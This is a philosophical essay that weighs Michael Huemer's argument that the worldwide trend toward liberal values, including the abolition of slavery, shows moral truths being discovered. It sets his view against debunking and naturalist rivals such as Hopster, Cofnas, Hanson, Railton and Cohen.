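Michael Huemer thinks slavery was abolished because it was unjust and people came to see that it was. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that rival explanations of the worldwide trend toward liberal values fail, so people have probably been discovering moral truths. This is a form of moral realism, but the argument doesn't rely on God or purpose, so an atheist could accept all of it.

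Huemer answers people who offer debunking explanations, which account for a belief without relying on its truth. If a hypnotist had planted a woman's opinions about slavery at random, she would have no reason to trust them, even if they happened to be right. Debunkers think emotion, upbringing and natural selection have shaped everyone's moral beliefs in a similar way. Huemer agrees that these influences are large. He cites twin research in which genes accounted for about half of the differences in political orientation, and allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may count as knowledge. But realism needs only some moral knowledge, so a debunker has to explain away liberal beliefs as well as illiberal ones.

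### Why genes, culture and logic might not be enough

Liberal values may have always helped people leave descendants, never helped, or begun to help only recently. If they always helped, they should have become common long before recorded history. If they never helped, natural selection explains why people used to reject them, which fits Huemer's argument, but not why people hold them now. If they began to help recently, natural selection has not had enough time to spread them. In a simple model in which each child inherits an outlook from one parent, a rise from 10 to 90 percent of the population multiplies the ratio of people with the outlook to people without it by 81. For that to happen in two generations, people with the outlook would need nine times as many surviving children as everyone else. Nobody thinks that opponents of racial segregation in the 1960s had nine times as many children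 as other people.

The same genes can have different effects in different conditions, so people might have evolved to be harsh when they are poor and threatened, and tolerant when they feel safe. Huemer answers that aristocrats were rich and safe for centuries and did much of the oppressing. He adds that evolution could not have prepared people for life in rich societies, because none existed until recently.

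Culture changes much faster than genes, and most people today learned from their culture that slavery is wrong. That leaves the question of why the culture changed. Historians can explain American emancipation partly by Abraham Lincoln's need to weaken the Confederacy, but other countries abolished slavery without a civil war. Slavery may have suited farms better than factories, but that would not explain why women gained the vote or why courts gave up torture. Suppose that six such changes had separate causes, and that each was as likely to go in an illiberal direction as a liberal one. The chance that all six would go in the liberal direction is:

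(1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent

A single cause that affected all six could make the same result likely. Huemer thinks that cause is the growing recognition of moral truth. The arithmetic supports a common cause but doesn't show what that cause is.

Peter Singer has suggested that reasoning itself widens people's moral concern. If someone cares about her own tribe and sees no morally relevant difference between it and the next, she ought to care about both. Huemer points out that the claim that there is no morally relevant difference is itself a moral claim, which people cannot derive from logic alone. He thinks they get such premises from intuition.

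### How people could discover moral truths

Huemer is a rational intuitionist. He believes people know some moral truths by reflection, using the same general ability that lets them know mathematical truths. An intuition, in this sense, is how a claim seems to someone who thinks about it before she has any argument for it. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, anyone can see without measuring them that Ann is taller than Carol. Huemer thinks people can see in a similar way, though much less reliably, that some ways of treating others are wrong.

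Antirealists often object that people would not disagree so much about morality if there were moral facts to know. Huemer replies that every field of knowledge began in disagreement. According to one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. The Iroquois held that a muskrat had built the land by piling mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree that the Earth formed from a cloud of gas and dust about 4.5 billion years ago. If there are moral facts, and people have some limited ability to know them, we should also expect moral opinion to begin in confusion and slowly converge.

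The comparison also helps Huemer explain how people can know something they picked up from their culture. Most people could not say how geologists worked out the age of the Earth, and would have believed something false about it if they had lived a thousand years ago. They nevertheless know the Earth's age, because their culture reached its view by a reliable method. Huemer thinks the same is true of the belief that slavery is wrong.

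The comparison is weaker for experts. In a 2020 survey, philosophers divided almost evenly among the three main theories of what makes actions right. Huemer can fairly reply that nearly all of them accept liberal values in his broad sense. But astronomers agree partly because observations can force them to give up a theory they like, and it is hard to say what observation would do the same to an aristocrat's belief in rank.

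Huemer trusts modern intuitions over the aristocrat's because the direction of the change suggests to him that people have been overcoming a bias. We would expect both genes and cultures to make people favour their own group and see conquest as glorious, and liberal values oppose these tendencies. Evolution can also explain why men hated adultery, since men whose wives were unfaithful risked raising another man's children. Traditional religious law made adultery punishable by death, but in most countries today it is at worst grounds for divorce.

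Huemer credits this to reformers who were slightly less biased than their neighbours. John Locke argued for religious toleration in 1689 but would not extend it to atheists, because he thought they had no reason to keep their promises. Later reformers started from Locke's position and went further. Huemer expects reformers to win in the long run, because people who can recognise their society's errors tend to argue well and to hold influential jobs.

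Educated reformers have also led societies in the wrong direction. In the early twentieth century, many American professors, doctors and progressive politicians supported eugenics, and state programmes sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them against their will. But Huemer needs reformers to be right only somewhat more often than they are wrong. Suppose each reform moves a society one step toward the truth or one step away, with a 55 percent chance of going toward it. After 101 reforms, the society has about an 84 percent chance of being closer to the truth than when it started, and after 401 reforms, about 98 percent. A small tendency toward the truth is therefore enough, but any other small, lasting tendency would also move a society in its direction. If each reform had a 55 percent chance of favouring whatever suited merchants, society would drift toward the values of merchants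 just as surely.

### Would moral truth lead anyone to expect liberalism?

Huemer's theory implies that people will converge on the truth. It implies that they will converge on liberal values only if liberal values are the truth. Suppose that someone who has not yet looked at history gives convergence on the truth a 60 percent chance if realism is correct, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the truth is liberal. Ignoring other ways in which the trend might arise, its probability under realism is:

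0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

If the trend has a 20 percent chance of happening without moral truths, it is very slightly less likely with them. Someone who gave liberalism an 80 percent chance of being the moral truth would instead put the trend's chance at 48 percent if there are moral truths, and the trend would then favour realism by more than two to one. The figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how plausible liberal values are apart from their success.

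Huemer sees this, and says that liberalism should rank high on anyone's list of candidates because it is so coherent. But a hierarchical morality can also be coherent. Aristotle based a theory of politics on natural differences of rank, and he would have thought liberalism very unlikely to be true. Most modern readers find it far more plausible than he would have, but the trend toward liberalism had already shaped the views they grew up with.

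### One history or many?

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who defended antirealism against Huemer in 2020, argues that the changes were connected, so there is no coincidence to explain. Campaigns against slavery and racism had much the same opponents. Women who had worked for abolition used its language of rights to demand the vote. Countries also influenced one another, as they did over abolition. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, 48 countries voted for it and none voted against, but they had negotiated the text together after the Second World War.

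This greatly weakens the calculation with six separate causes. By itself, it explains only why countries moved together, not why they moved toward liberal values. If Germany had won the Second World War, imitation and coercion might have spread a racial hierarchy instead. Hopster therefore adds that many countries went through similar changes in wealth, technology and trade, and so faced similar problems. People who deal with strangers from many nations need rules that all of them can accept, and equal treatment is an obvious candidate. He also thinks people learned from the world wars what violent nationalism leads to.

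A realist can accept nearly all of this. If people concluded from the death camps that racial persecution was evil, Huemer would say they learned a moral truth. Hopster would say they learned what persecution does to people and turned against it. Both would expect support for human rights to rise after 1945, so the rise doesn't favour either explanation.

### Why did abolition come when it did?

Hopster's main historical case comes from Nigel Pleasants, who argued in 2010 that people tolerated slavery because they could not imagine doing without it, not because they failed to see that it was wrong. People objected to slavery long before a movement against it succeeded. In the fourth century, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa asked what price could buy a being made in God's image. In 1773 the Virginian politician Patrick Henry wrote to a Quaker that he could not justify owning slaves, but was "drawn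 along by the general inconvenience of living here without them". Pleasants thinks abolitionists succeeded only when the spread of wage labour had shown that an economy could run without slaves.

If insight alone ended slavery, it is hard to explain why abolition took so long. The order of events also fits Pleasants's view. Vermont, which had few slaves and plenty of free farmers, outlawed slavery in its constitution in 1777. Brazil's coffee planters resisted abolition until the 1880s, when Italian immigrants began arriving in large numbers to work for wages.

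But economic self-interest doesn't fully explain abolition. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes slavery in the Americas as very productive and profitable, and cites the historian Seymour Drescher, who called Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 "econocide". The Britons who paid for the country's campaign against the trade had little to gain from it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

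These figures refute the claim that slavery ended because it stopped being profitable. Pleasants claims instead that wage labour made slavery seem dispensable, which could be true even if slavery was still profitable. One difficulty for his account is that wage labour was common in England well before English ships began carrying slaves, so an alternative was available for centuries before many people there thought it mattered. In Haiti, enslaved people destroyed slavery by force in the 1790s without waiting for a wage economy.

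Wage labour probably made abolition easier, and moral conviction also contributed. Julia Hermann defends a similar view in *The dynamics of moral progress*, where she treats social and economic conditions as the main cause of progress but thinks changes in belief are deeply intertwined with them. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Rehren (2024) points out that moral reasoning can cause progress directly or indirectly. For example, a pamphlet might persuade its readers, or inspire a boycott that changes the minds of people who never read it.

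Even if moral conviction played a large role in abolition, that would not establish moral realism, because an antirealist can fight slavery with conviction in the name of her own values. Realists and antirealists disagree about whether the abolitionists' beliefs had anything to do with a moral truth that did not depend on them, and the dates of abolition can't settle that.

### Can consistency replace intuition?

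Hopster answers the problem of the missing moral premise with consistency reasoning, an idea he takes from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. People dislike treating similar cases differently. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may feel pressure to find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind about one. Many reformers have argued this way. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi observed that gentlemen condemned a man who stole peaches, and condemned a murderer more, but praised a ruler who attacked another state.

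This explains how reformers can reach unpopular conclusions without any special insight. But a person can remove an inconsistency by giving up either of the conflicting views. The dog owner could decide that dog fighting is acceptable. In the 1850s, the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh noticed that Southerners defended slavery for Black workers as a kindness but would not allow it for white ones. He concluded that slavery would be good for many white workers too.

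Hopster concedes that consistency doesn't determine the direction, and relies on experience and social conditions to supply it. These can explain why Fitzhugh failed, since white workers did not want to be slaves and many could vote. Huemer would say that most people could also see that Fitzhugh had extended the wrong judgement. Consistency reasoning therefore leaves less for intuition to explain, but it doesn't show that intuition explains nothing.

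### Is it just wealth?

In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes wealth as a simpler common cause. He reports that one of the two main factors by which national values differ is higher in richer nations and rises as nations grow richer, and that unusual jumps in wealth go with unusual jumps in values. He thinks this factor covers a large share of the changes that Huemer wants to explain.

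Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the spread of liberal values to changes in fashion. Ornate clothes signaled wealth until the Industrial Revolution made them cheap. Fashion therefore changed in a consistent direction, even though nobody had discovered an objectively correct way to dress.

Hanson also responds to Huemer's point about aristocrats. Within a nation, he says, people who hold these values more strongly are not richer on average. Living in a rich society may change people's values even if being rich within it does not. Similarly, rich societies have far fewer children per family than poor ones, but rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number.

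He adds an objection from probability theory, which is that rational learners should not be able to predict which way their own opinions will move. Suppose a woman is 50 percent sure that a practice is wrong. She is about to hear an argument that is equally likely to leave her 80 percent sure or 20 percent sure. Her expected future confidence is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

An ideal learner who knew that an argument would leave her 80 percent sure of a claim would already be 80 percent sure of it. The opinions of ideal learners would therefore not move steadily in one direction for centuries. But Huemer never says that people are ideal learners. If biases wear off slowly, opinion can drift toward the truth in a direction an outsider could predict, as it did when the public gradually accepted that the Earth was very old.

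The more serious challenge for Huemer is that values can become less liberal when incomes fall. In 2000 the sociologists Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported that in Russia and several other formerly communist countries, where incomes had collapsed, survey answers had moved back toward the less trusting and less tolerant pattern of poorer societies. By contrast, people who lose their jobs do not usually lose their knowledge of facts such as the age of the Earth. Huemer can say that hardship makes people more biased, but then wealth explains much of the change in values.

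Wealth doesn't explain everything either. Qatar is one of the richest countries in the world per person, but it has no competitive national elections and homosexuality is illegal there. Democracy has declined since 2005, although average world income has risen considerably. Hanson says the choice between his theory and Huemer's "isn't even close", which is too confident. But wealth does predict which countries will be more liberal at a given time, and moral truth can't do that by itself because it is the same everywhere.

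### Self-interest and safety

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that most people have always wanted liberal treatment for themselves. Anthropologists have found that nomadic foragers do not let one man give orders to another, and that they share meat from large animals with the whole group. Cofnas infers that early humans overthrew their dominant males and kept anyone else from taking their place. Farming then supported large populations and armies, and states with strong hierarchies conquered or absorbed their neighbours. Ordinary people still resented their rulers, but defeating an army was much harder for peasants than restraining a bully was for a few dozen foragers.

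On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older condition. This weakens the comparison with science, since nobody thinks modern astronomers recovered knowledge that foragers had and farmers lost. But moral equality for everyone was still new. Equality among foragers held mainly between men of the same group, and some settled foragers on the Pacific coast of North America kept slaves.

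Cofnas thinks liberal values spread because one group's success encouraged the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard the new state constitution read aloud, including its declaration that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of women two years after the revolutionaries had published one for men. Cofnas asks why the first groups did not extend these rights to everyone if they had discovered a moral truth. He concludes that they were pursuing their own interests, and sees no reason to think the groups that followed had better motives.

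Cofnas explains the decline of violence in a similar way. People in violent societies usually hate the danger but are afraid to disarm first. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for frequent raids, told an anthropologist that they were tired of fighting but could not trust the others. Once a state can punish attackers, everyone can be peaceful without having to trust the others. As violence becomes rarer, people grow more sensitive to it, and they begin to find public executions intolerable, and then all executions. Cofnas also notes that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although Americans already disapproved of murder before then.

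The murder rate has little bearing on Huemer's evidence that values have also changed. Many people once admired conquerors and duellists, and Cofnas has to treat that admiration as forced on them by the dangers of the time.

Self-interest also can't explain why people help others at their own expense, so Cofnas gives empathy a large role. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved people, and it turned many white readers against slavery. A realist might say that sympathy helped these readers see that slavery was wrong. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because it led animals to help their relatives, as well as partners who might help them in return, so there's no reason to expect it to detect moral truth.

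This reply is weaker than the rest of Cofnas's case. Eyesight also evolved, and nobody distrusts it for that reason. Cofnas would need to show that empathy is unreliable, not just that it evolved. Stowe's readers also felt sympathy for strangers who would never repay them, which goes beyond what empathy evolved to do. Cofnas can explain this as a by-product of an instinct that doesn't distinguish strangers from friends very well, while Huemer can explain it as reason correcting the instinct. We would expect the same sympathy on either theory.

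Cofnas concludes only that if realism and antirealism both predict convergence, then convergence by itself supports neither. That conclusion is fair, and it is enough to block Huemer's argument, which depends on the debunkers having no good explanation of convergence. Huemer does not appear to have published a reply to either Cofnas or Hopster.

### A realism that welcomes self-interest

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) agrees that Cofnas has defeated the argument for Huemer's kind of realism, in which moral truths are independent of what people want. But Arvan thinks Cofnas has unintentionally supported another kind, which Arvan calls Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, in which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their aims in the long run. On this view, if oppression provokes revolt and equality lets people cooperate safely, then people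 who adopt liberal values out of self-interest are getting morality right.

Defenders of this view disagree about the details. David Gauthier starts from people competing for scarce goods, and argues that each does best by keeping to terms that everyone could freely accept. Arvan starts from uncertainty about one's own future. He argues that someone who can't know what her life will be like in twenty years should avoid wronging others, because cheats and thieves so often end up badly, and should choose principles that would be fair whoever she turned out to be. Arvan thinks it is an advantage that these theories describe different routes to liberal values, because historians could in principle find out which route people took.

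His view is realist only in a broad sense, since it makes moral truth depend on people's aims. It still leaves room for error, because people can be badly mistaken about how to get what they want.

The evidence would also support less than Arvan suggests. If historians found that slaveholding societies always collapsed into revolt and that people gave up slavery to avoid this, they would have shown that slavery was imprudent, but not that its imprudence made it wrong. Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives, and that this raises a question about whether moral rules apply to everyone. Most people would say that a planter who died rich and peacefully in 1800 was still wrong to own slaves. That judgement fits easily with Huemer's theory but is hard to reconcile with Arvan's.

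Other realists identify moral facts with natural facts about human welfare, and they too can accept most of what Cofnas says about history. His argument is most damaging to realists who, like Huemer, think that moral truths cause nothing.

### How could truths that cause nothing explain history?

Huemer accepts that injustice doesn't push anything around, even in people's brains. He thinks it can still explain abolition, because to explain an event can be to show that it was to be expected. His explanation runs as follows:

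1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. People would therefore probably come to believe that it is.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they believe are seriously unjust.
5. People would therefore probably abolish slavery.

The reasoning is sound if the first premise is true, but Hopster and Cofnas doubt that premise. Hopster argues that if moral truths have no effect on anyone, it is a mystery how reformers found them. Philosophers of mathematics face the same puzzle, since numbers don't seem to cause anything either. Huemer uses the parallel as a defence. He says that people plainly know some mathematics, so knowledge doesn't require causal contact with the facts.

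That answers the claim that such knowledge is impossible, but it doesn't show that moral intuition is reliable. Mathematical ability has a natural explanation that moral insight lacks. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, would probably have left fewer descendants. Correct arithmetic helped ancestors survive because it matched the number of lions. Nothing similar explains why ancestors who recognised the equality of strangers would have survived more often, and Huemer himself says that evolution favoured the opposite belief.

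He could reply that people evolved a general power of reasoning and then applied it to ethics, just as they applied it to prime numbers, which no ancestor needed. This is possible, but mathematicians can check each other's proofs from shared starting points, whereas a liberal and an aristocrat disagree about the starting points.

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, accepts that moral progress has occurred but argues that Huemer's kind of realism explains it badly. Social scientists who think that trade brings peace by making nations friendlier can check whether peace follows trade. Huemer's theory gives no comparable way to predict when a reformer will grasp a moral truth, or to tell a real insight from a convincing mistake. Leffler thinks that realists who tie moral facts more closely to the natural world avoid this problem. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, goes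 further, defending the reality of moral progress but arguing that realism cannot account for it.

A realist's best answer to these critics is that the causes of a discovery don't show that there was nothing to discover. Better lenses and rich patrons explain why astronomers discovered Jupiter's moons in the seventeenth century and not the twelfth. In the same way, wealth and safety may have freed people to think clearly about morality. But a full history of the astronomers' belief would include the moons, since light from them entered the telescope. On Huemer's view, a full causal history of the belief that slavery is wrong would not include slavery's wrongness, so leaving it out would not make a historian's predictions any worse.

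### Evidence that could favour one side

| Observation | If people are discovering moral truths | If interests and conditions drive the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oppressed people lead revolts | Possible, since victims can recognise injustice | Expected |
| People campaign for strangers at their own cost | Expected | Requires empathy as well as self-interest |
| Tolerance falls when incomes collapse | Requires hardship to cloud people's judgement | Expected |
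| Separate societies reach liberal values without wealth or outside pressure | Expected, at least eventually | Surprising if it happens often |

Huemer's best opportunity is in the last row, and ancient history contains a few promising cases. Mozi and his followers taught that people should care about other families and states as they do about their own. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved that expressed remorse for a bloody conquest, urged respect for all religious sects and restricted the killing of animals. Neither Mozi nor Ashoka lived in a rich industrial society, and they almost certainly knew nothing of each other.

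Hopster could attribute the Mohists' views to empathy and consistency reasoning, which people have everywhere. Huemer would also have to explain why the ideas did not last. Mohists travelled to defend small states against attack and became expert at holding city walls. Their school disappeared soon after a conqueror united China in 221 BCE.

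## Would an objective moral standard have to lie beyond nature?

The disappearance of the Mohists did not show that they had been wrong to condemn wars of conquest. Anyone who says this is comparing two moralities and preferring the one that lost. The British writer C. S. Lewis thought such comparisons make sense only if there is a real standard of right and wrong. Lewis (1952), in *Mere Christianity*, a book based on his wartime radio talks for the BBC, argued roughly as follows:

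1. Some changes in morality have been improvements.
2. A change is an improvement only if it brings people closer to some standard.
3. That standard is different from both the old morality and the new one.
4. There is therefore a "real Right" that does not depend on what anyone thinks.

In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis compares moral ideas with ideas of New York. One person's idea of the city can be truer than another's because there is a real city. If each person meant only a town he imagined, neither could be mistaken.

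The weak point is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. One ruler could match it better than another, even though people had made the bar and chosen its length. An antirealist who fights slavery measures societies against her own values in much the same way.

Lewis would reply that people could have chosen a different bar, just as they could have chosen to drive on the other side of the road. He thinks morality is more like the multiplication table, which children also learn from teachers but which nobody could have chosen to make different. Most people do think about cruelty this way, since they don't believe universal approval would have made it fine. But the antirealist can agree with them, because she judges that imaginary world by her actual values. Lewis accurately describes how people think about morality,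 but he doesn't show that anything beyond human attitudes makes their thoughts true.

Lewis also argues that moralities differ less than they seem to, because many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. People no longer execute witches because they no longer believe that witches exist. Lewis sees no moral advance in this, and says that nobody would call a man humane for giving up mousetraps because he thought there were no mice in his house. If he is right, the end of witch trials was an advance in knowledge rather than morality. But a change in factual belief doesn't explain why Christians stopped burning heretics, since they still think some people hold heretical opinions.

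Even if Lewis's argument fully succeeded, it would not refute naturalism, since a moral standard could be as real as New York and just as natural. Later in the book, Lewis argues separately that a power behind the universe would make itself known to us as an inner command, because it could not be part of the universe, just as an architect can't be a wall of the house he designs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar medieval argument. Thomas Aquinas observed that some things are better than others. He thought that people who rank things this way are implicitly comparing them with something that has the greatest possible goodness, which he identified with God. But one number can be larger than another even though there is no largest number. Perhaps one society can also be better than another even though there is no perfect society for either to resemble.

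### Progress without a destination

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes progress toward a goal from progress away from a problem. A doctor who cures a patient's malaria can know that his health has improved without having a picture of perfect health. Kitcher thinks ethics began tens of thousands of years ago, when people in small bands depended on one another but often failed to respond to one another's needs. They made rules to deal with the resulting conflicts, and later generations have made progress when they have solved such problems better.

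Kitcher tests this account against history. According to Rottschaefer (2012), Kitcher examines the abolition of slavery, women's rights and gay rights in some detail. He also considers older changes, including the rejection of "an eye for an eye" and the Greek move from a warrior's personal honour to the common good of the city.

Kitcher can still speak of moral truth, but he defines it by progress. On his account, a moral claim is true if people would adopt it while making progress and would keep it however much further they progressed. He therefore can't follow Huemer in using moral truth to explain why people make progress, since his definition of truth already depends on progress.

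Deciding which problems count is difficult. In 1850 the United States Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act to help slaveholders recover people who had escaped, a problem the slaveholders took very seriously. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher proposes to settle such cases by imagining a discussion among everyone affected, in which they have the facts right and try hard to understand one another. The slaveholders' complaint would not survive a discussion that included the people who had escaped. But a slaveholder would deny that those people had an equal claim to be heard. Kitcher can answer that moral rules exist to make people respond to one another's needs. But if the rules first arose to keep the peace within a band, a shared hatred of the next band might have served that purpose too.

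In "Moral Progress Without Moral Realism" (2010), Catherine Wilson argues that moral progress resembles scientific progress, in which people persuade their colleagues that one theory is better supported than its rival and eventually call it true. She thinks people can do the same in ethics without supposing that a realm of moral facts exists.

The history of women's education shows how this might work. In 1873 the Boston physician Edward Clarke warned that college study damaged women's reproductive health. Women graduates then organised a survey of 705 of their own, published in 1885, which found them about as healthy as other women. This removed the factual support for a leading argument against educating women. Yet a man who thought wives should obey their husbands could have accepted every figure in the survey and still opposed women's colleges. Wilson's comparison with science works best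 where the two sides disagree about facts, but by Lewis's mousetrap rule those cases involve the least moral progress.

Kitcher and Wilson both give up the idea of a single moral standard that existed for people to discover. Kitcher accepts that two traditions might each go on solving their problems and never agree, without either being mistaken. Someone who only wants to say that abolition was progress can reasonably accept this too, but it concedes too much for someone who thinks at most one of two conflicting moral codes can be right.

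### Human interests as the standard

The American philosopher Peter Railton thinks a firmer standard can consist entirely of facts about people. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) starts from the difference between what people want and what is good for them. In one example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. If he fully understood his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead. Clear fluids are therefore in his interest, whether he knows it or not.

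Railton extends this account from one person to everyone. An arrangement is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. A whole society can therefore be mistaken about what is right, just as Lonnie can be mistaken about whether milk is good for him.

Railton also thinks rightness helps explain history. When a society neglects a group's interests, the group's members are likely to become frustrated, even if they believe the society is just. Low morale and disrespect for authority may appear long before anybody complains of injustice. The frustration may have little effect for generations if the group is scattered or afraid. But if repression weakens, or people stop believing change is impossible, they can press for better treatment and sometimes get it. His examples include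 revolts against feudalism and campaigns for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. He adds that rebels often want only to defend their customary rights, but bring about a new order unintentionally.

This account predicts that people will agree early on rules against violence, theft and breaking promises, because nearly everyone can commit these wrongs or suffer from them. It predicts that they will be slower to condemn slavery, caste and the subjection of women, because the people who benefit from these have most of the power. That is roughly what happened. Huemer's intuitionism can accommodate the same order only by adding that power distorts people's moral judgement.

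Railton expects at most an uneven trend toward including groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". He points out that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't organise, so he thinks their interests are taken into account only when other people identify with them. The same is true of farm animals, and his theory would lead one to expect the growth of industrial farming.

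If Railton is right, moral progress would have a moral explanation, since societies would improve partly because wrongful arrangements provoke resistance. But every part of that explanation, from the neglected interests to the strike or the revolt, belongs to the natural world. Railton recalls a teacher who thought moral realism was the question whether the universe cares what we do. He agrees that it doesn't, but says that moral values can be "objective without being cosmic".

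Because Railton's standard adds up everyone's interests, it could justify sacrificing a few people for the benefit of many. If ten people each lost 50 units of well-being and a thousand people each gained one, the total would rise by 500. Railton could give extra weight to fair distribution, but he admits that the historical patterns are too coarse to distinguish between such closely related standards. The historical evidence might therefore support his general approach without showing whether it was wrong to sacrifice the ten.

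The other drawback of Railton's view concerns the authority of morality. David Hume described a "sensible knave" who is generally honest but cheats whenever he can do so safely. Railton would say that the knave acts wrongly but may have no reason to stop, because stopping would not serve any of his aims. Railton compares this with logic. A man whose memories of two old acquaintances contradict each other has made a logical error, but he may have no good reason to spend a week looking for it. Many people will find the comparison unsatisfying because they think the harm the knave does to others gives him a reason to stop.

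### Did injustice help to end slavery?

The philosopher Joshua Cohen offers a similar explanation of abolition. Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, took his title from the image that Parker and King had used, but his account doesn't depend on God. As Michael Blake (2012), in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, sets it out, the reasoning is:

1. Slavery conflicted with the slaves' interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
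2. This conflict led slaves to resist and other people to object on moral grounds.
3. Their opposition made slavery costly and harder to preserve.
4. The same conflict is what made slavery unjust.
5. The injustice of slavery is therefore part of the reason it ended.

In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people joined a revolt at the end of 1831. The colonial authorities crushed it and executed hundreds, but the revolt helped convince many people in Britain that slavery could be maintained only by repeated bloodshed. Parliament voted for abolition in 1833. This fits Cohen's account better than Pleasants's, in which the spread of wage labour was decisive, although both causes could have contributed.

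An obvious objection is that the slaves' interests fully explain what happened. A historian could describe the revolt, the executions and the vote without the word "unjust", seemingly without losing anything. Neil Sinclair describes the realist's hope that injustice could explain protest movements in the way that electric charge explains why an oil drop hangs between two plates. But a physicist couldn't explain why the drop didn't fall without mentioning the charge. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, therefore asks whether moral facts belong in the best explanation of events, which is a harder test than whether they are relevant.

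Some realists reply that injustice takes many forms, and that only a moral word picks out what they have in common. Suppose one society revolts because its legal system is discriminatory, and another because its incomes are extremely unequal. Explaining each revolt only by its particular cause misses the fact that unjust societies tend to provoke revolts. Liggins (2016), in *Grounding, explanation, and multiple realization in mathematics and ethics*, compares this with floor tiles. Neither seven tiles nor eleven can form a rectangle of more than one row, because both numbers are prime. Describing each tile separately would leave out what the two cases share.

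Liggins argues that the objector can avoid this reply by choosing a less specific non-moral fact. Such a fact is easy to find in Cohen's case, since discriminatory laws and extreme poverty both conflict with the basic interests of many people, and a historian can say so without making a moral judgement. The appeal to variety therefore does little to help Cohen.

A better answer in his account is that the interests and the injustice are not rival explanations. If slavery was unjust because of what it did to the slaves, then explaining its end by what it did to them already means explaining it by the facts that made it unjust. Similarly, saying that water put out a fire means giving the same explanation as saying that H₂O did. This is a good defence for a realist who thinks injustice consists in such facts. But it gives an antirealist no reason to become a realist, because she can accept the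 whole history and deny that it contains any moral facts. It also doesn't help Huemer, who thinks moral truths are something over and above the natural facts.

A further problem is that frustrated interests can cause unrest whether or not anyone has been wronged. Abolition threatened the interests of American slaveholders, and eleven states left the Union and fought a war. Cohen could reply that an interest in one's own freedom is deeper than an interest in owning other people, and so produces more lasting resistance. Enslaved people did resist for centuries, while the Confederacy lasted four years. But white Southerners continued to resist racial equality long after losing the war.

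Blake also points out that after federal troops withdrew from the South in the 1870s, white governments brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant. A historian who records only that slavery was abolished in 1865 may be following the institution's name more closely than its effects. Blake also thinks people are very good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just, as when poorer Americans vote against policies that would narrow the gap between rich and poor. He concludes that an institution's injustice may be almost no guide to how long it will last.

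This is more damaging to the idea of a moral arrow than to Cohen's explanation of abolition. Smoking can explain one man's lung cancer even though most smokers never get the disease. In the same way, injustice could have helped end slavery even if most unjust institutions survive. But for there to be a moral arrow, injustice must make institutions in general end sooner. Cohen's single case can't establish that, however convincing it is.

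### Reasons without a lawgiver

Some philosophers think the moral standard does lie beyond nature, but that nobody put it there. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher and an atheist, has defended a view of this kind for decades. A man with a severe headache has a reason to take an aspirin, and Nagel thinks the pain also gives other people a reason to help him. These reasons don't depend on whether anyone cares about the man. Nagel thinks claims about reasons can simply be true, without describing invisible objects or forces, and that we can't translate them into claims about physics or psychology.

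This view can explain Lewis's example of a person who hears a drowning man's cry. The person may feel a desire to help and a stronger desire to stay safe, and may also judge that he ought to help. Lewis says that this judgement can't be one of the desires, just as a sheet of music can't be one of the notes on the piano. Nagel could agree, and say that the person is recognising a reason to help. It isn't obvious that such a reason needs an author in the way that a sheet of music needs a composer.

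Nagel applied his realism to history in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023). He thinks moral truth concerns the reasons people have, and that these must be reasons they could come to recognise. Astronomical truth is different, since the Earth went round the Sun for billions of years before anyone could have known it. The reasons people could recognise depend partly on the ideas and institutions of their time, so in his view only some moral advances are discoveries of what was true all along.

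A Roman could see as well as anyone that a beaten slave was in pain, and that pain gave him a reason not to beat the slave. He could not have known the arguments for religious freedom that Europeans worked out after generations of war between Catholics and Protestants. On Nagel's view, Romans may not have had all the reasons those arguments describe.

Nagel's view fits a history in which people had to invent some of the ideas they now use to judge their ancestors. But it is hard to reconcile with a moral standard that existed before the universe, since part of the standard would have come into being during history. It also risks excusing too much, because if a society's ideas could make a reason inaccessible, a sufficiently closed society might make some of its own cruelties permissible. Nagel can limit this problem by insisting that the most basic reasons, such as those that come from pain,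 have been accessible to everyone.

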